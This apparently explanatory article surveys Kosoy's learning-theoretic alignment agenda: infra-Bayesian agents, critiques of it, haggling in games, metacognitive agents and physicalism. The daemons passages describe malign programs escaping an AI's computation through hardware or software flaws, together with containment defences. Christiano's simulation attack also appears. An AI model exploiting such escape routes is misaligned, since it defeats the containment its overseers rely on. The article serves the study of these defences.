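The worst-case rule also has a justification from axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that anybody whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose as if maximising the worst-case expected utility over some set of distributions. The distinctive condition is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles should never mind letting a coin decide between them. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black or a bet on yellow has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them is a hedge that guarantees a one-in-three chance. The theorem doesn't determine which set of distributions a person should have, so it can't show that a particular agent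 isn't too pessimistic. Asked whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would turn out to be infra-Bayesian, Kosoy guessed that it would, at least approximately, which is a stronger claim that no theorem yet supports.

### Two rival approaches

The 2023 report lists two other ways to deal with nonrealizability. One relies on simplicity priors such as Solomonoff's. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits in a sequence like the one above, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. Matolcsi found this guarantee missing from infra-Bayesianism. But the guarantee covers only prediction, and an agent that acts can be misled more easily. In an example of Matolcsi's, the agent's observations spell out a Morse code message promising a reward for playing a bad action until some later date. On that date, a new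 message contains an apology and another promise. With an unfortunate prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may keep playing the bad action for much of its life.

The other approach, agnostic reinforcement learning, aims for a regret bound with an extra term proportional to the distance between the true world and the nearest hypothesis. This term grows with every step, so an agent whose best hypothesis is slightly wrong keeps losing a little reward. Appel and Kosoy add that such results usually require the hypothesis to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail in some states. Kosoy doesn't regard the approach as a true competitor, because a suitable infra-Bayesian hypothesis with penalties can express the same guarantee.

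### Matolcsi's review

Matolcsi spent three and a half months studying the theory as a MATS fellow and explained his doubts in *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023). He found surprisingly few results for the intimidating number of formulas, although he thought the output impressive for two people working on hard problems. Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood the original series of posts. Matolcsi advised newcomers interested in the theory's questions to try their own ideas first rather than spend months on the mathematics. He also suspected that some mathematicians, himself included, had chosen the subject because it suited their training.

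Matolcsi and Kosoy disagreed about what counts as a result. Matolcsi distinguished internal results, which develop the theory itself, from external ones, which answer a question people had asked before the theory existed. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the rest as internal. Kosoy answered that the original question was how to build a theory of intelligent agents, and that regret bounds for bandits are early steps towards it. She argued that a strong enough bound would itself be evidence that an algorithm satisfying it was close to general intelligence.

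Later work favours Kosoy on this point. Her paper on bandits came out after Matolcsi wrote. The 2025 bound for robust MDPs counts as external by his standard because it improves on a bound that other researchers had proved for their own reasons. It appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field.

Matolcsi's other main objection was to the whole project of studying ideal agents. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence, so he loosely approximated an ideal agent. But Matolcsi argued that a better grasp of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped the British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. He expected the first dangerous AIs to be similarly far from any ideal. Kosoy guessed that the theory would still offer useful insights into real systems, seen as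 approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. The regret bounds are not evidence for either side, because none of them applies to a neural network.

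## What happened to the plan's treatment of several agents?

An agent that can't describe its world exactly will have particular trouble with other agents, which may be as complex as itself. In 2018 Kosoy proposed games as a test of incomplete models. If these models let an agent cope with a world more complex than its hypotheses, two agents that use them should play each other sensibly. She could show this only for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and wrote that the answer for more general games was unknown.

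Zero-sum games are the easy case because the opponent really is Murphy, the adversary that an infra-Bayesian agent plans against. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins a penny if the coins match, and Bob wins it if they don't. If Alice tosses her coin, she breaks even on average whatever Bob does, and no strategy guarantees her more. The same is true of Bob. When both toss, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, infra-Bayesian learners that can randomize also converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with many states, as long as each has a correct hypothesis about the game.

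Planning for the worst case works badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Only defecting guarantees at least 1, so two players who assume the worst both defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated. Obtaining the guaranteed payoff also isn't much of an achievement, because an agent can do it by learning only its own rewards, as *Fixed points in mortal population games* notes.

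### The grain-of-truth problem

An ordinary Bayesian agent learns to predict its opponent only if its prior gives some weight to the opponent's actual behaviour. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a "grain of truth", and two equally complex agents usually can't both have one. If Alice simulates Bob, her simulation has to include Bob's simulation of her, which includes her simulation of him, without end. The same difficulty arises in the game of matching pennies. If neither player randomizes and each can predict the other perfectly, Alice will match Bob's choice and Bob will choose the opposite of Alice's, which is impossible.

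Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in which every agent can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that also consult it. But many reflective oracles are possible, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Kosoy objects that someone would in effect have to coordinate the design of all the agents in advance.

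An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need an exact model of another agent. It can use a hypothesis such as "Bob cooperates whenever I cooperated in the previous round", which may be true however complicated Bob is and leaves the rest of his behaviour unspecified.

Other agents also make traps more likely, because they can remember past moves. For example, a player known as Grim cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects forever. Anyone who tries defecting against Grim can never again get a payoff of more than 1 per round.

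### Two aims and three possible relations

Games had earlier served only as a test, but by 2023 they were also a subproblem of their own, with two aims. One was to derive more of classical game theory, such as Nash equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum, from learning theory. The other was to derive superrationality, the kind of cooperation players can reach when each knows that the others reason similarly.

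Kosoy didn't know how the aims were related and thought three answers were conceivable. A theory of superrationality might have to build on classical game theory, the two theories might be largely independent, or it might be a mistake to expect learning agents to follow classical game theory at all. Her three research directions are based on different possible answers.

**Population games** are meant to provide a setting in which classical game theory is worth deriving. Large populations of players meet in random groups on each turn, so nobody is likely to face the same opponent twice. This removes much of the reason to cooperate for the sake of future rounds, though Kosoy was unsure whether it removes enough to justify the classical theory. A fixed point is a state of the populations that stays the same from one turn to the next. At least one always exists. Under very mild assumptions about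 how the players learn, every fixed point is approximately a Nash equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the players become more patient. Kosoy wanted to know whether populations that start elsewhere move towards a fixed point, because if they don't, the result is little help in predicting what learners will do.

**Logit equilibria** might produce cooperation within classical game theory itself. In a logit equilibrium, players choose better strategies more often, but not always the best one. The probability of a strategy is proportional to e^(β·U), where U is its total reward against the opponent's mix of strategies and β measures how reliably the player favors better strategies.

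Take a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 1,000 rounds, and compare two strategies. Always-defect needs no explanation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player's total reward is:

| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Tit-for-tat | 999 | 2,000 |

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat scores only one point less than always-defect, so with β = 0.1 a player chooses always-defect about 52% of the time and tit-for-tat about 48%. Against an opponent who mixes the strategies in those proportions, tit-for-tat scores about 1,475 on average and always-defect about 1,001. This makes a player more than 10²⁰ times as likely to choose tit-for-tat as always-defect,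 so mutual defection does not last.

The argument depends on how precise the players are relative to the length of the game. With β = 10, a player facing a defector chooses tit-for-tat only about once in 22,000 times. This is too rare to make up for the lost point over 1,000 rounds, so defection survives, but it is frequent enough over a million rounds.

Kosoy conjectured that something similar holds in every repeated game if the strategies are finite-state machines with enough states. In the right limit, any logit equilibrium would be Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

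The infra-Bayesian veil of ignorance doesn't use classical game theory. If two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma without randomizing, each finds that the other always makes the same choice it does. They can then only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so even a simple learner ends up cooperating.

If the players have different roles, their actions differ, but they all still run the same policy. Kosoy treats this as a version of Newcomb's problem in which Murphy must correctly predict what the agent would do in every role before a role is drawn at random. She calls this hypothesis a clone law. Under it, the best policy maximizes the average payoff across the roles, weighted by their probabilities.

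For example, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 3. If an agent is equally likely to have either role, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average, so the agent gives. If it has an 80% chance of being the donor, giving is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points, so it keeps the point. An agent cannot learn from observation how likely it was to receive another role, so these probabilities must come from its prior. Kosoy describes them as a "notion of fairness", because they determine which of the Pareto-efficient outcomes the clones choose.

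Clone laws are difficult to learn efficiently because the state of the world has to include Murphy's prediction of the agent's whole policy, which a finite number of states can't capture. Assuming that the players are exact copies is also at least as demanding as assuming a shared reflective oracle. Kosoy hoped to relax the exact-copy assumption. An agent could find out its own utility function only on waking up, so its policy would have to cover every utility function it might have received. She also wanted to show that agents with similar priors end up with similar policies and play close to Pareto efficiency.

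### Infra-Bayesian haggling

The main progress came from an idea that wasn't on the 2023 list. Kosoy drafted it, and Hanna Gabor worked it out in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024). The players can have different priors and hypotheses, and nobody has to coordinate their designs. Each player knows its own rewards but not necessarily the others'.

A player starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the others. Each hypothesis is a small machine with a finite number of states. For every state and every action of the player, it specifies which moves the others might make. The list always includes a hypothesis that allows any move at any time, which no observation can refute. Every hypothesis has a value, the most that the player can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The player then follows a simple procedure:

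1. Discard every hypothesis that past moves have contradicted.
2. Find the hypotheses with the highest value among those left.
3. Draw one of them at random, with probabilities taken from the prior.
4. Follow the best plan for it until the others make a move it excludes, then return to step 1.

The player is pessimistic within a hypothesis but optimistic when choosing among hypotheses. Gabor calls the value of the current hypothesis the player's demand. Demands start high and fall as the other players refuse to meet them, so the process resembles haggling.

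In the prisoner's dilemma, both players begin with the hypothesis that the other will tolerate constant defection, which would earn them 3 per round. Both defect, and both hypotheses fail at once. They then try hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs, such as one in which the other player tolerates defection most of the time. These also fail, because the game can't give both players that much.

Eventually both demands fall to about 2. Many of the hypotheses at this level treat a particular sequence of moves as a password: if a player makes those moves, the other will cooperate from then on, as long as the first player does. The opponent has no such rule, but if both players happen to finish their passwords in the same round, both start to cooperate. Neither then sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, so they cooperate forever.

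Such a coincidence is likely if the passwords vary enough in length. There are over a million sequences of 20 moves, but if each player can be at any of 20 points in a password, there are only 400 combinations of positions, so the players should finish together before they run out of passwords. On this basis, Gabor conjectures that in games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, the probability that the players find it approaches 1 as they consider larger machines, as long as passwords keep a fixed share of the prior.

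The prior determines who gets the better deal in the prisoner's dilemma:

- If the priors are similar, the players will probably settle on mutual cooperation and get 2 each.
- If player 1 has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it lowers its demands sooner. It may end up always cooperating while player 2 defects in one round out of four, which gives player 1 an average of 1.5 and player 2 an average of 2.25.
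- If player 1 has far fewer, its demand may fall all the way to 1. The hypothesis that allows any move has this value, and the best plan for it is to defect. Most likely both players then defect forever.

For two players in general, Gabor conjectures that the result is either close to Pareto-efficient or gives one player only its guaranteed minimum, while the other does as well as it can given that. A prior that favours simple hypotheses would also favour simple agreements. If three people win a prize for putting the letters A, B and C in the same order, most choose ABC, and Gabor expects haggling to lead to similarly obvious choices.

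### What haggling can guarantee

Gabor proved a guarantee for players with a finite list of hypotheses. If at least one of a player's hypotheses about the other players is true, the player's average reward approaches or exceeds the value of that hypothesis as the player becomes more patient. False hypotheses don't prevent this, because there are finitely many and each causes only a limited loss of reward before it fails. She then extended the guarantee to the infinite set of all hypotheses of this kind by giving more patient players longer lists. Neither result shows that haggling leads to cooperation, because a password hypothesis usually isn't true when a player adopts it and becomes true only if the other player is ready at the right moment.

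Both results also assume that a player can always return to the starting state of a hypothesis, which rules out opponents like Grim. They set no upper limit on how long the haggling takes, which seems a serious gap because players may have to work through an enormous number of passwords at each level of demand. The player with more ambitious hypotheses gets more, so designers have a reason to build stubborn agents. If all of them did, agreement would take even longer.

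With three or more players, some can form a coalition that secures its members' demands whatever the others do. In one of Gabor's examples, each of three players names a partner, and two who name each other share a reward while the third loses out. Once a pair forms, its members have no reason to change. But before knowing who will be left out, each player would expect to do better if no pair formed. In another example, two players settle on a deal even though another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

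Gabor's players also can't have hypotheses that involve chance. They can only approximate an opponent who defects at random 1% of the time as one who defects every hundredth round. The open problems include proving the conjectures, extending the method to random behaviour, and finding an algorithm that doesn't have to be set for a particular degree of patience. Players using such an algorithm would keep trying for better deals, occasionally breaking an agreement and then, with luck, negotiating their way back to one.

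### Where the problem stands

When Kosoy reviewed the 2023 report, she called haggling the most promising direction for handling several agents. She was more guarded in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, and noted that she could hardly be impartial about her own idea. She considered the argument informal and wrote that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present", so Gabor's conjectures still need a precise statement.

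She likes the idea because it predicts more than Nash equilibrium does. In a repeated game, almost any division that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum can be a Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium hardly narrows down the outcome. The stable results of haggling, which she calls haggling equilibria, are typically Pareto-efficient in two-player games. She had a proof or argument that two-player games always have an efficient haggling equilibrium, but didn't know whether this was true of games with more players.

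Kosoy saw two ways to complete the theory. Researchers could make haggling equilibrium a separate requirement and look for efficient algorithms that reach it. Or they could show that any agent with strong enough single-agent guarantees will reach it anyway, in which case cooperation would need no special theory. She also thought agents might fall into types and be able to count on cooperation only within their own type, as with reflective oracles. Classical game theory, one of the two aims in 2023, is no longer a necessary step in any of these.

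She gave several reasons why the answer matters for alignment. An AI and its user are two agents, and so are an AI and the improved version it might build. An AI may also have to represent its user in dealings with others, or serve several users at once.

The 2025 regret bound for robust MDPs is the most directly relevant to games of the group's later results. It gives a quantitative bound for the zero-sum case, which Kosoy already understood in 2018, but it doesn't show that two such agents would cooperate.

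None of the example projects Kosoy listed in February 2025 is specifically about games, perhaps because Gabor had already written up haggling. Multi-agency is one of the three focus areas in the funding summary, where Kosoy still describes "multiple approaches" to the grain-of-truth problem and doesn't single out haggling. She also aims for a better account of how rational agents should choose when others are involved, based on a sound theory of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

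## How did agents that reason about their own computations enter the plan?

In delegation, bandits and haggling, an agent learns only from what happens in the outside world. A metacognitive agent can also run programs and learn from their outputs, so it can improve by thinking. Kosoy's 2018 plan contained no such agent, but two of its four parts, on recursive self-improvement and daemons, dealt with an AI's own computation. Later work on metacognitive agents took up questions from both parts.

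### Self-improvement and escaping programs in 2018

Kosoy had only a few ideas about recursive self-improvement. One was to treat self-modification as a game whose players are all the versions the AI could turn into. The running version makes the moves, and one possible move is to hand control to another version. A theorem about such games would also apply to self-modification. She thought the players might be able to share a single goal, since the theory could treat any change of goals as a trap.

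She also asked where the gains would come from. The AI's first algorithm would probably already run in polynomial time and have nearly the best possible regret bound. The remaining gains would come from fitting the algorithm to the AI's particular hardware, which the AI would have to learn about. Each gain makes the search for the next one faster, up to the limit set by the best possible implementation. Suppose that limit is about 1,000 times the original speed, or ten doublings. If the first doubling takes ten days and each later one requires the same amount of computation, the AI completes all ten in just under 20 days. Kosoy wanted to know whether realistic conditions could produce such rapid improvement, but had no result.

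The part on daemons distinguished two ways a malign program inside the AI's reasoning could do harm. A Cartesian daemon works through the AI's ordinary outputs, as in Christiano's attack. A non-Cartesian daemon breaks out of the computation, for example by exploiting a physical side effect of running on a chip or a software flaw that lets it overwrite the rest of the AI. An ordinary regret bound doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the AI affects the world only through the actions it chooses.

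Kosoy's preferred defence in principle was homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting it. A daemon inside the encrypted computation could send meaningful information outside only through the official outputs. This requires a cipher that even a quantum computer can't break, and that nothing inside the computation can reach unknown physics more powerful than quantum computing. The key would also have to be kept well away from the AI's hardware.

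Encryption would slow the AI so much that it might lose to unaligned competitors, unless its developers had spare computing power or a government budget. Kosoy therefore considered formal verification as an alternative. Engineers would model the software, the hardware and the immediate surroundings, then prove that no program could break the system from within and that very little information could leak out. Since some leak is probably unavoidable, she also wanted an argument that the aligned AI would defeat a daemon that could exploit only that leak. She did not yet know what physical assumptions the argument would need.

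### An agent with a computer

The idea of a metacognitive agent goes back to at least September 2019, when Kosoy discussed the role of logic with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski pointed out that someone who has just learned the rules of chess is limited by thinking time, not by the number of games they have played. A good theory should explain how such a player can improve before their first real game, and Demski expected the explanation to involve logic.

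Kosoy liked the aim but was not convinced that logic has a meaningful connection to achieving goals. She suggested connecting a reinforcement learner to a computer that can run any program for a limited time, an idea she called half-baked. On 19 September 2019 she renamed the idea "Turing reinforcement learning", after the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program.

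The designers of an ordinary learner decide in advance which hypotheses it will spend computing time on. An agent with a computer can itself choose which programs to run and when. Its hypotheses can also include claims about programs, such as "the river level each morning equals the output of program P".

Kosoy soon added a scheme that shows what the agent gains. Suppose P is 100 bits long but takes two days to run, and the agent has one hour to set a floodgate. Because P is short, the agent can learn it from a modest number of mornings of observing the river, but P's forecasts always come too late. A second program, Q, gives the same outputs in a minute but is 10,000 bits long. Learning from the river alone that Q is right would take perhaps a hundred times as many mornings. But the agent can compare P and Q on its computer whenever it is idle. Once it knows that they are equivalent, the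 observations that supported P also support Q, and it can use Q to set the floodgate in time.

Kosoy proposed turning this into a theorem. The number of physical observations an agent needs should depend only on the complexity of its physical hypothesis (here, that the river follows P), and the number of computations only on the complexity of its mathematical hypothesis (that P equals Q). She had not worked out the details, and the scheme does not explain how the agent would find Q among the 2^10,000 programs of the same length.

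### Beliefs about programs

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the framework again, to "metacognitive agents", because "reinforcement learning" usually implies that the environment has no traps. It is direction 6 of the eighteen in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The agent has an external interface, through which it acts and observes, and an internal one, through which it runs programs and sees their output. It has beliefs about both, and these beliefs can depend on each other, as in the river example.

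Kosoy was most interested in a version that puts all beliefs about the outside world "inside quotation". The prior over worlds is then a program, and the agent may be unsure what that program outputs. The agent predicts an observation by combining the prior with its beliefs about the relevant computations.

For example, suppose the prior gives a 60% chance that the next observation will be the output of program X and a 40% chance that it will be the output of program Y. The agent has run neither. It thinks X outputs 1 with a probability of 90% and Y with a probability of 20%, so it expects a 1 with a probability of

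0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%

The agent then runs X and gets 0. If this result doesn't change its beliefs about Y, its forecast probability falls to 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, even though it has made no new observations of the world.

A bounded agent that reasons about its own computations can use hypotheses that it could never compute in full. "The world is drawn from the Solomonoff prior" is a short statement, even though nobody can calculate all its consequences. If the world is computable, the agent has a hypothesis that describes it exactly, and it is uncertain only about what certain programs do. Nonrealizability remains, because no computable hypothesis can correctly describe the outputs of all programs. The agent therefore still needs incomplete hypotheses of the infra-Bayesian kind, but now for mathematics and not necessarily for physics.

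### Why traps make planning hard

In 2023, Kosoy wanted an agent that reasons about its own computations mainly because traps make even approximately Bayes-optimal planning NP-hard, including when there are few hypotheses. For example, an agent might have to set 300 switches on a machine in order, each up or down, without being able to change a switch afterwards. Each hypothesis specifies three switches and a position for each. If the hypothesis is true, the machine starts as soon as one of the three is in its specified position, and then gives a reward forever. If the machine hasn't started after the last switch, it burns out. The agent considers 1,000 such hypotheses equally likely.

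Each hypothesis is deterministic and has about 300 states, and an agent that knew the true one could easily start the machine. But the Bayes-optimal policy has to start it under as many of the 1,000 hypotheses as possible, and finding the best combination of 300 switches is a well-known NP-hard problem. If the machine could not burn out, the agent could keep trying random combinations, because each attempt starts it with a probability of 7/8.

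The hardness result applies to "a small number of hypotheses", but that number must grow with the problem, though only moderately. With three deterministic hypotheses, an agent can plan separately for each of the seven combinations that might remain consistent with the evidence. With 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations.

One response, direction 7, is to look for the best approximation that an efficient algorithm can guarantee. For some NP-hard problems, theorists know the exact limit. In the switch example, random settings succeed under 7/8 of the hypotheses on average, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8 for every list of hypotheses. Kosoy hoped for a similar limit for Bayesian planning in general, measured from the performance of some fixed policy. She thought this much less likely if planning is harder than the NP-complete problems, for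 example PSPACE-hard. Such a limit would show what is possible in the worst case, which may be little better than guessing, as in the switch example.

### Learning from safe computations

A metacognitive agent instead looks for structure in the particular problem it faces. Suppose all 1,000 hypotheses happen to name at least one switch in the "up" position. Then setting every switch to "up" always works. The agent might notice this while simulating the machine, and could check it by trying the plan under each hypothesis. It can make any number of mistakes in the simulations, because burning out a simulated machine does no harm.

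Kosoy has since outlined how this might work in general. Given any history of actions and observations, the agent can run a program to compute its prior's prediction of what comes next. A "metalearning" algorithm analyzes these programs to look for a simpler description of the prior. The description might be a small machine that specifies which actions are safe, together with a guarantee that safe actions cause no long-term loss. A "metacontrol" algorithm then acts in the world as if the simpler description were the whole truth.

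In the simplest version, the agent finishes studying before it takes its first action. In a more realistic version, it keeps studying its current beliefs as evidence comes in. Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee opportunistic because it applies only when the agent's beliefs at some point have a useful simple description, which the agent can then exploit. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because an agent can still encounter a list of hypotheses with no exploitable pattern.

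The metacognitive approach also doesn't solve the two-button problem, since no amount of computation reveals which button is good. The agent can only act on its prior there, or learn about the physical world when that is easy. Delegation handled this problem better because the advisor supplied the missing information, but the metacognitive approach doesn't need an advisor to be available.

The approach assumes that running most programs does not cause irreversible harm, even though the outside world may be full of traps. If so, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary programs but fails for non-Cartesian daemons. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an agent that is dogmatically certain that its computations have no side effects. That agent may simulate a malign agent, which then escapes.

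Kosoy suggested in a footnote that the agent could slightly randomize the code it runs each time, so that a program relying on a precise hardware flaw would usually fail. She expected this to lead to guarantees, possibly related to quantilization, but gave none. A small risk per run could still add up for an agent that runs billions of programs. She did not return to the encrypted box of 2018, but she acknowledged that adjusting an AI's prior to account for side effects might make the AI less capable, much as encryption would have made it slower.

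### How it differs from logical induction

MIRI had been studying a closely related problem called logical uncertainty, which concerns what a reasoner should believe about mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The best-known result is logical induction, an algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to such statements. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from limited losses. Kosoy thought logical induction might have a role in her framework, and she compared the two on four points.

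| | Logical induction | What Kosoy wants from a metacognitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | accurate beliefs | high expected utility in the outside world |
| Speed of learning | guarantees in the limit, with no useful rates | choosing which programs to run, so that a reasonable number is enough |
| Computing time | not a concern of the present theory | eventually practical |
| Use of what it learns | no change in how it learns | improvement of its own learning |

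The second point is partly that an agent can choose which evidence it gets. A logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, so it may have to go through an astronomical number of irrelevant ones before it reaches those it needs. An agent that chooses its own programs can run the relevant programs first.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because logical induction is an algorithm with proved properties, while the last column of the table lists aims. Demski had also questioned the first point in 2019. He thought logical induction explained what it means to make good conjectures in mathematics, and that this was valuable whether or not it helped an agent earn reward. Kosoy accepted that logical induction had influenced her move towards incomplete models, but didn't think logic was the important part.

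The two lines of research have since moved closer together. In her review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that Appel's work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds had important connections to a form of Garrabrant's method, and that a unified picture of both was finally emerging. The betting market that Appel and Kosoy used to produce estimates for robust bandits resembles the market in logical induction.

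A guarantee about reward also needs a benchmark, and Kosoy later explained why it should lie between the two obvious ones. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a bet on whether some program will output 0 or 1, and wins a point if it is right. It has time to run 80% of the programs and knows nothing about the rest. An agent that can't use its computer can guarantee only 0.5 points per bet, by tossing a coin, which is too easy to match. A logically omniscient agent knows every output and earns 1 point per bet, which no real agent can match. A metacognitive agent with the right hypotheses can guarantee 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 points per bet, and Kosoy wants a learner to approach this benchmark.

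She thinks that regret bounds of this type would describe agents more powerful than ordinary infra-Bayesian ones. In principle, a theorist could express the same requirement as an ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis with penalties, but that hypothesis would be so odd that probably nobody would think of it without starting from metacognition.

### Learning a program by asking questions

For a concrete starting point, Kosoy turned to research on learning automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of states. The field is notorious for its impossibility results, but it has one successful method, in which the learner identifies an unknown automaton by asking two types of question. It can ask what the automaton outputs on an input of its choice. It can also propose a complete automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive an input on which the two automata give different outputs.

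For example, a learner might have to identify an automaton that reads a string of bits and outputs "yes" if the number of 1s is divisible by three. The learner tries the empty string and gets "yes", then tries 1 and 11 and gets "no" both times. It proposes a machine with two states, which outputs "yes" until it reads a 1 and "no" forever after. The counterexample is 111, for which the right output is "yes". This shows that 1 and 11 must lead to different states, because adding another 1 gives "no" after 1 and "yes" after 11. The learner then proposes a machine with three states, which is correct.

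The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states. A 20-state automaton that reads bits has about 10⁵⁸ possible tables, so a learner that tried them one by one would never finish. The river example lacked a way to find the right program without searching through all of them, and a method of this kind could supply part of that.

An agent can answer the first type of question by running a program. Nobody will answer the second type directly, but there are substitutes. If the agent cares about inputs from a known source, it can test its proposal on random samples from that source. A proposal that is wrong more than 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance of failing at least one of 500 tests. If the agent has to predict one output after another, it can use its current proposal until a prediction fails, which gives it a counterexample. The number of mistakes then stays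 polynomial.

Kosoy asked whether planning could work in the same way. The agent would propose a hypothesis about computations that simplifies its prior enough to make planning feasible, then test the resulting plan against the full prior. If the plan did worse than the hypothesis predicted, the failure would have to yield a counterexample, and the agent would revise the hypothesis. She initially assumed that the agent can efficiently sample from its prior and that such counterexamples are available. The algorithms for learning automata are proved to work, but their use for planning was only a research question.

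Automata are also too simple for most purposes, and an automaton with many states can have a short description. Kosoy would therefore like the number of questions to depend on description length in a richer language, such as string machines.

### Self-improvement as learning to learn

Some of a metacognitive agent's hypotheses are about which priors work well for computations, so the agent can use what it learns to improve its own learning. Kosoy calls this recursive metalearning. She first presented a formal version in a 2023 talk and later wrote it up as a short note.

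In this account, a hypothesis can include a prior over more detailed hypotheses, which guides further learning. For example, an agent might learn that the laws of its world tend to be symmetric, which is a reason to favour symmetric laws from then on. If a certain law takes 40 bits to describe in the agent's original language but only 25 bits given this preference, its weight rises by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, so the agent needs much less evidence to accept it.

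Kosoy's definition has two conditions. First, the agent must have a good regret bound for its class of hypotheses, though the bound may depend on how complex the true hypothesis is. Second, for every hypothesis in the class, the class must also contain a "metahypothesis" that adopts the prior that hypothesis recommends and is not much more complex than the original. An agent that learns a true hypothesis can then also benefit from its recommendation, and the recommended prior may contain hypotheses with recommendations of their own.

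A metahypothesis risks being circular. It asserts that the belief some program describes is true, but what the program describes depends on what programs output, which is what the belief is about. Kosoy resolved this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool of game theory, which guarantees that at least one consistent interpretation exists. But she did not give an example of an agent that meets the definition.

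The definition is narrower than the 2018 idea of recursive self-improvement, since the agent improves its prior but doesn't rewrite its code or adapt to its hardware. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether self-improvement could be explosively fast.

In another note, Kosoy asks whether an agent could ever run out of mathematics to learn. She suspects not, but found this tricky to state precisely. Her first version, that every true hypothesis leaves out some fact, is too weak because an agent could memorize the missing fact. Her second, that every true hypothesis leaves out infinitely many facts, is also too weak because one fact can settle infinitely many others. For example, once an agent can recognize that programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0, otherwise…" depend on the condition, learning that 2 + 2 = 4 tells it what infinitely many programs output. Her third version requires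 that every true hypothesis have a more detailed true version that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observations. She considers this very probable but hasn't proved it.

### From short notes to a focus area

Kosoy wrote in her review that the framework "seems increasingly important", but she could refer readers only to her notes and the recorded talk. In February 2025, she listed metacognitive agents first among possible student projects and again referred readers to notes, which suggests that nobody had written a full account by then. The framework is a focus area in the funding summary, where Kosoy also expects it to explain logical uncertainty.

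The framework's priority has risen much faster than the number of theorems about it. Bandits have regret bounds, and haggling has at least a guarantee for each player. For metacognitive agents, Kosoy has published definitions, a fixed-point argument and several sketches, but no regret bound and no algorithm with a proved guarantee. There is a theorem that planning with traps is hard, but it describes the obstacle rather than a way around it. Kosoy seems to give the framework high priority because so much else depends on it, including her physicalist model of agents, which builds on beliefs about computations.

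## Why did the agenda turn to a physicalist model of agents?

In 2018 Kosoy dealt with the boundary between an agent and its world by treating damage to the agent, such as a robot falling off a cliff, as a kind of trap. Delegation partly addressed this danger, since an advisor who avoids cliffs teaches the robot to avoid them too.

But the agent still described the world only as a source of observations, and still favoured the shortest such description. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made this a key problem of its own, called Cartesian privilege. Kosoy formulated it while thinking about Christiano's attack, in which a distant superintelligence simulates an AI's experiences. She thinks one can justify the problem without mentioning alignment.

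### The cost of a privileged position

The equations of physics describe particles and fields without specifying an observer. To predict what a robot's camera will record, an AIXI-like agent needs those equations plus a bridge rule, which locates the robot in the universe and translates its surroundings into pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel argue that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Christiano's attacker can exploit this by making the simulated experiences easy to locate in its own universe, which shortens the bridge rule. If this saves 500 bits overall, the robot initially considers the simulation about 10¹⁵⁰ times more likely than the real world.

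The agent would also have to take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of physics. "All pixels are black" is a short description in the language of pixels, so a hypothesis in which everything changes at that moment needs few extra bits. In the language of particles, a towel over a camera is a very complicated event, and a law of physics that mentioned it would be very long.

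Such an agent also cannot learn anything from theories about its origin, because it takes its own existence for granted and so has nothing for them to explain. People count evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for the theory, and they can then use the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

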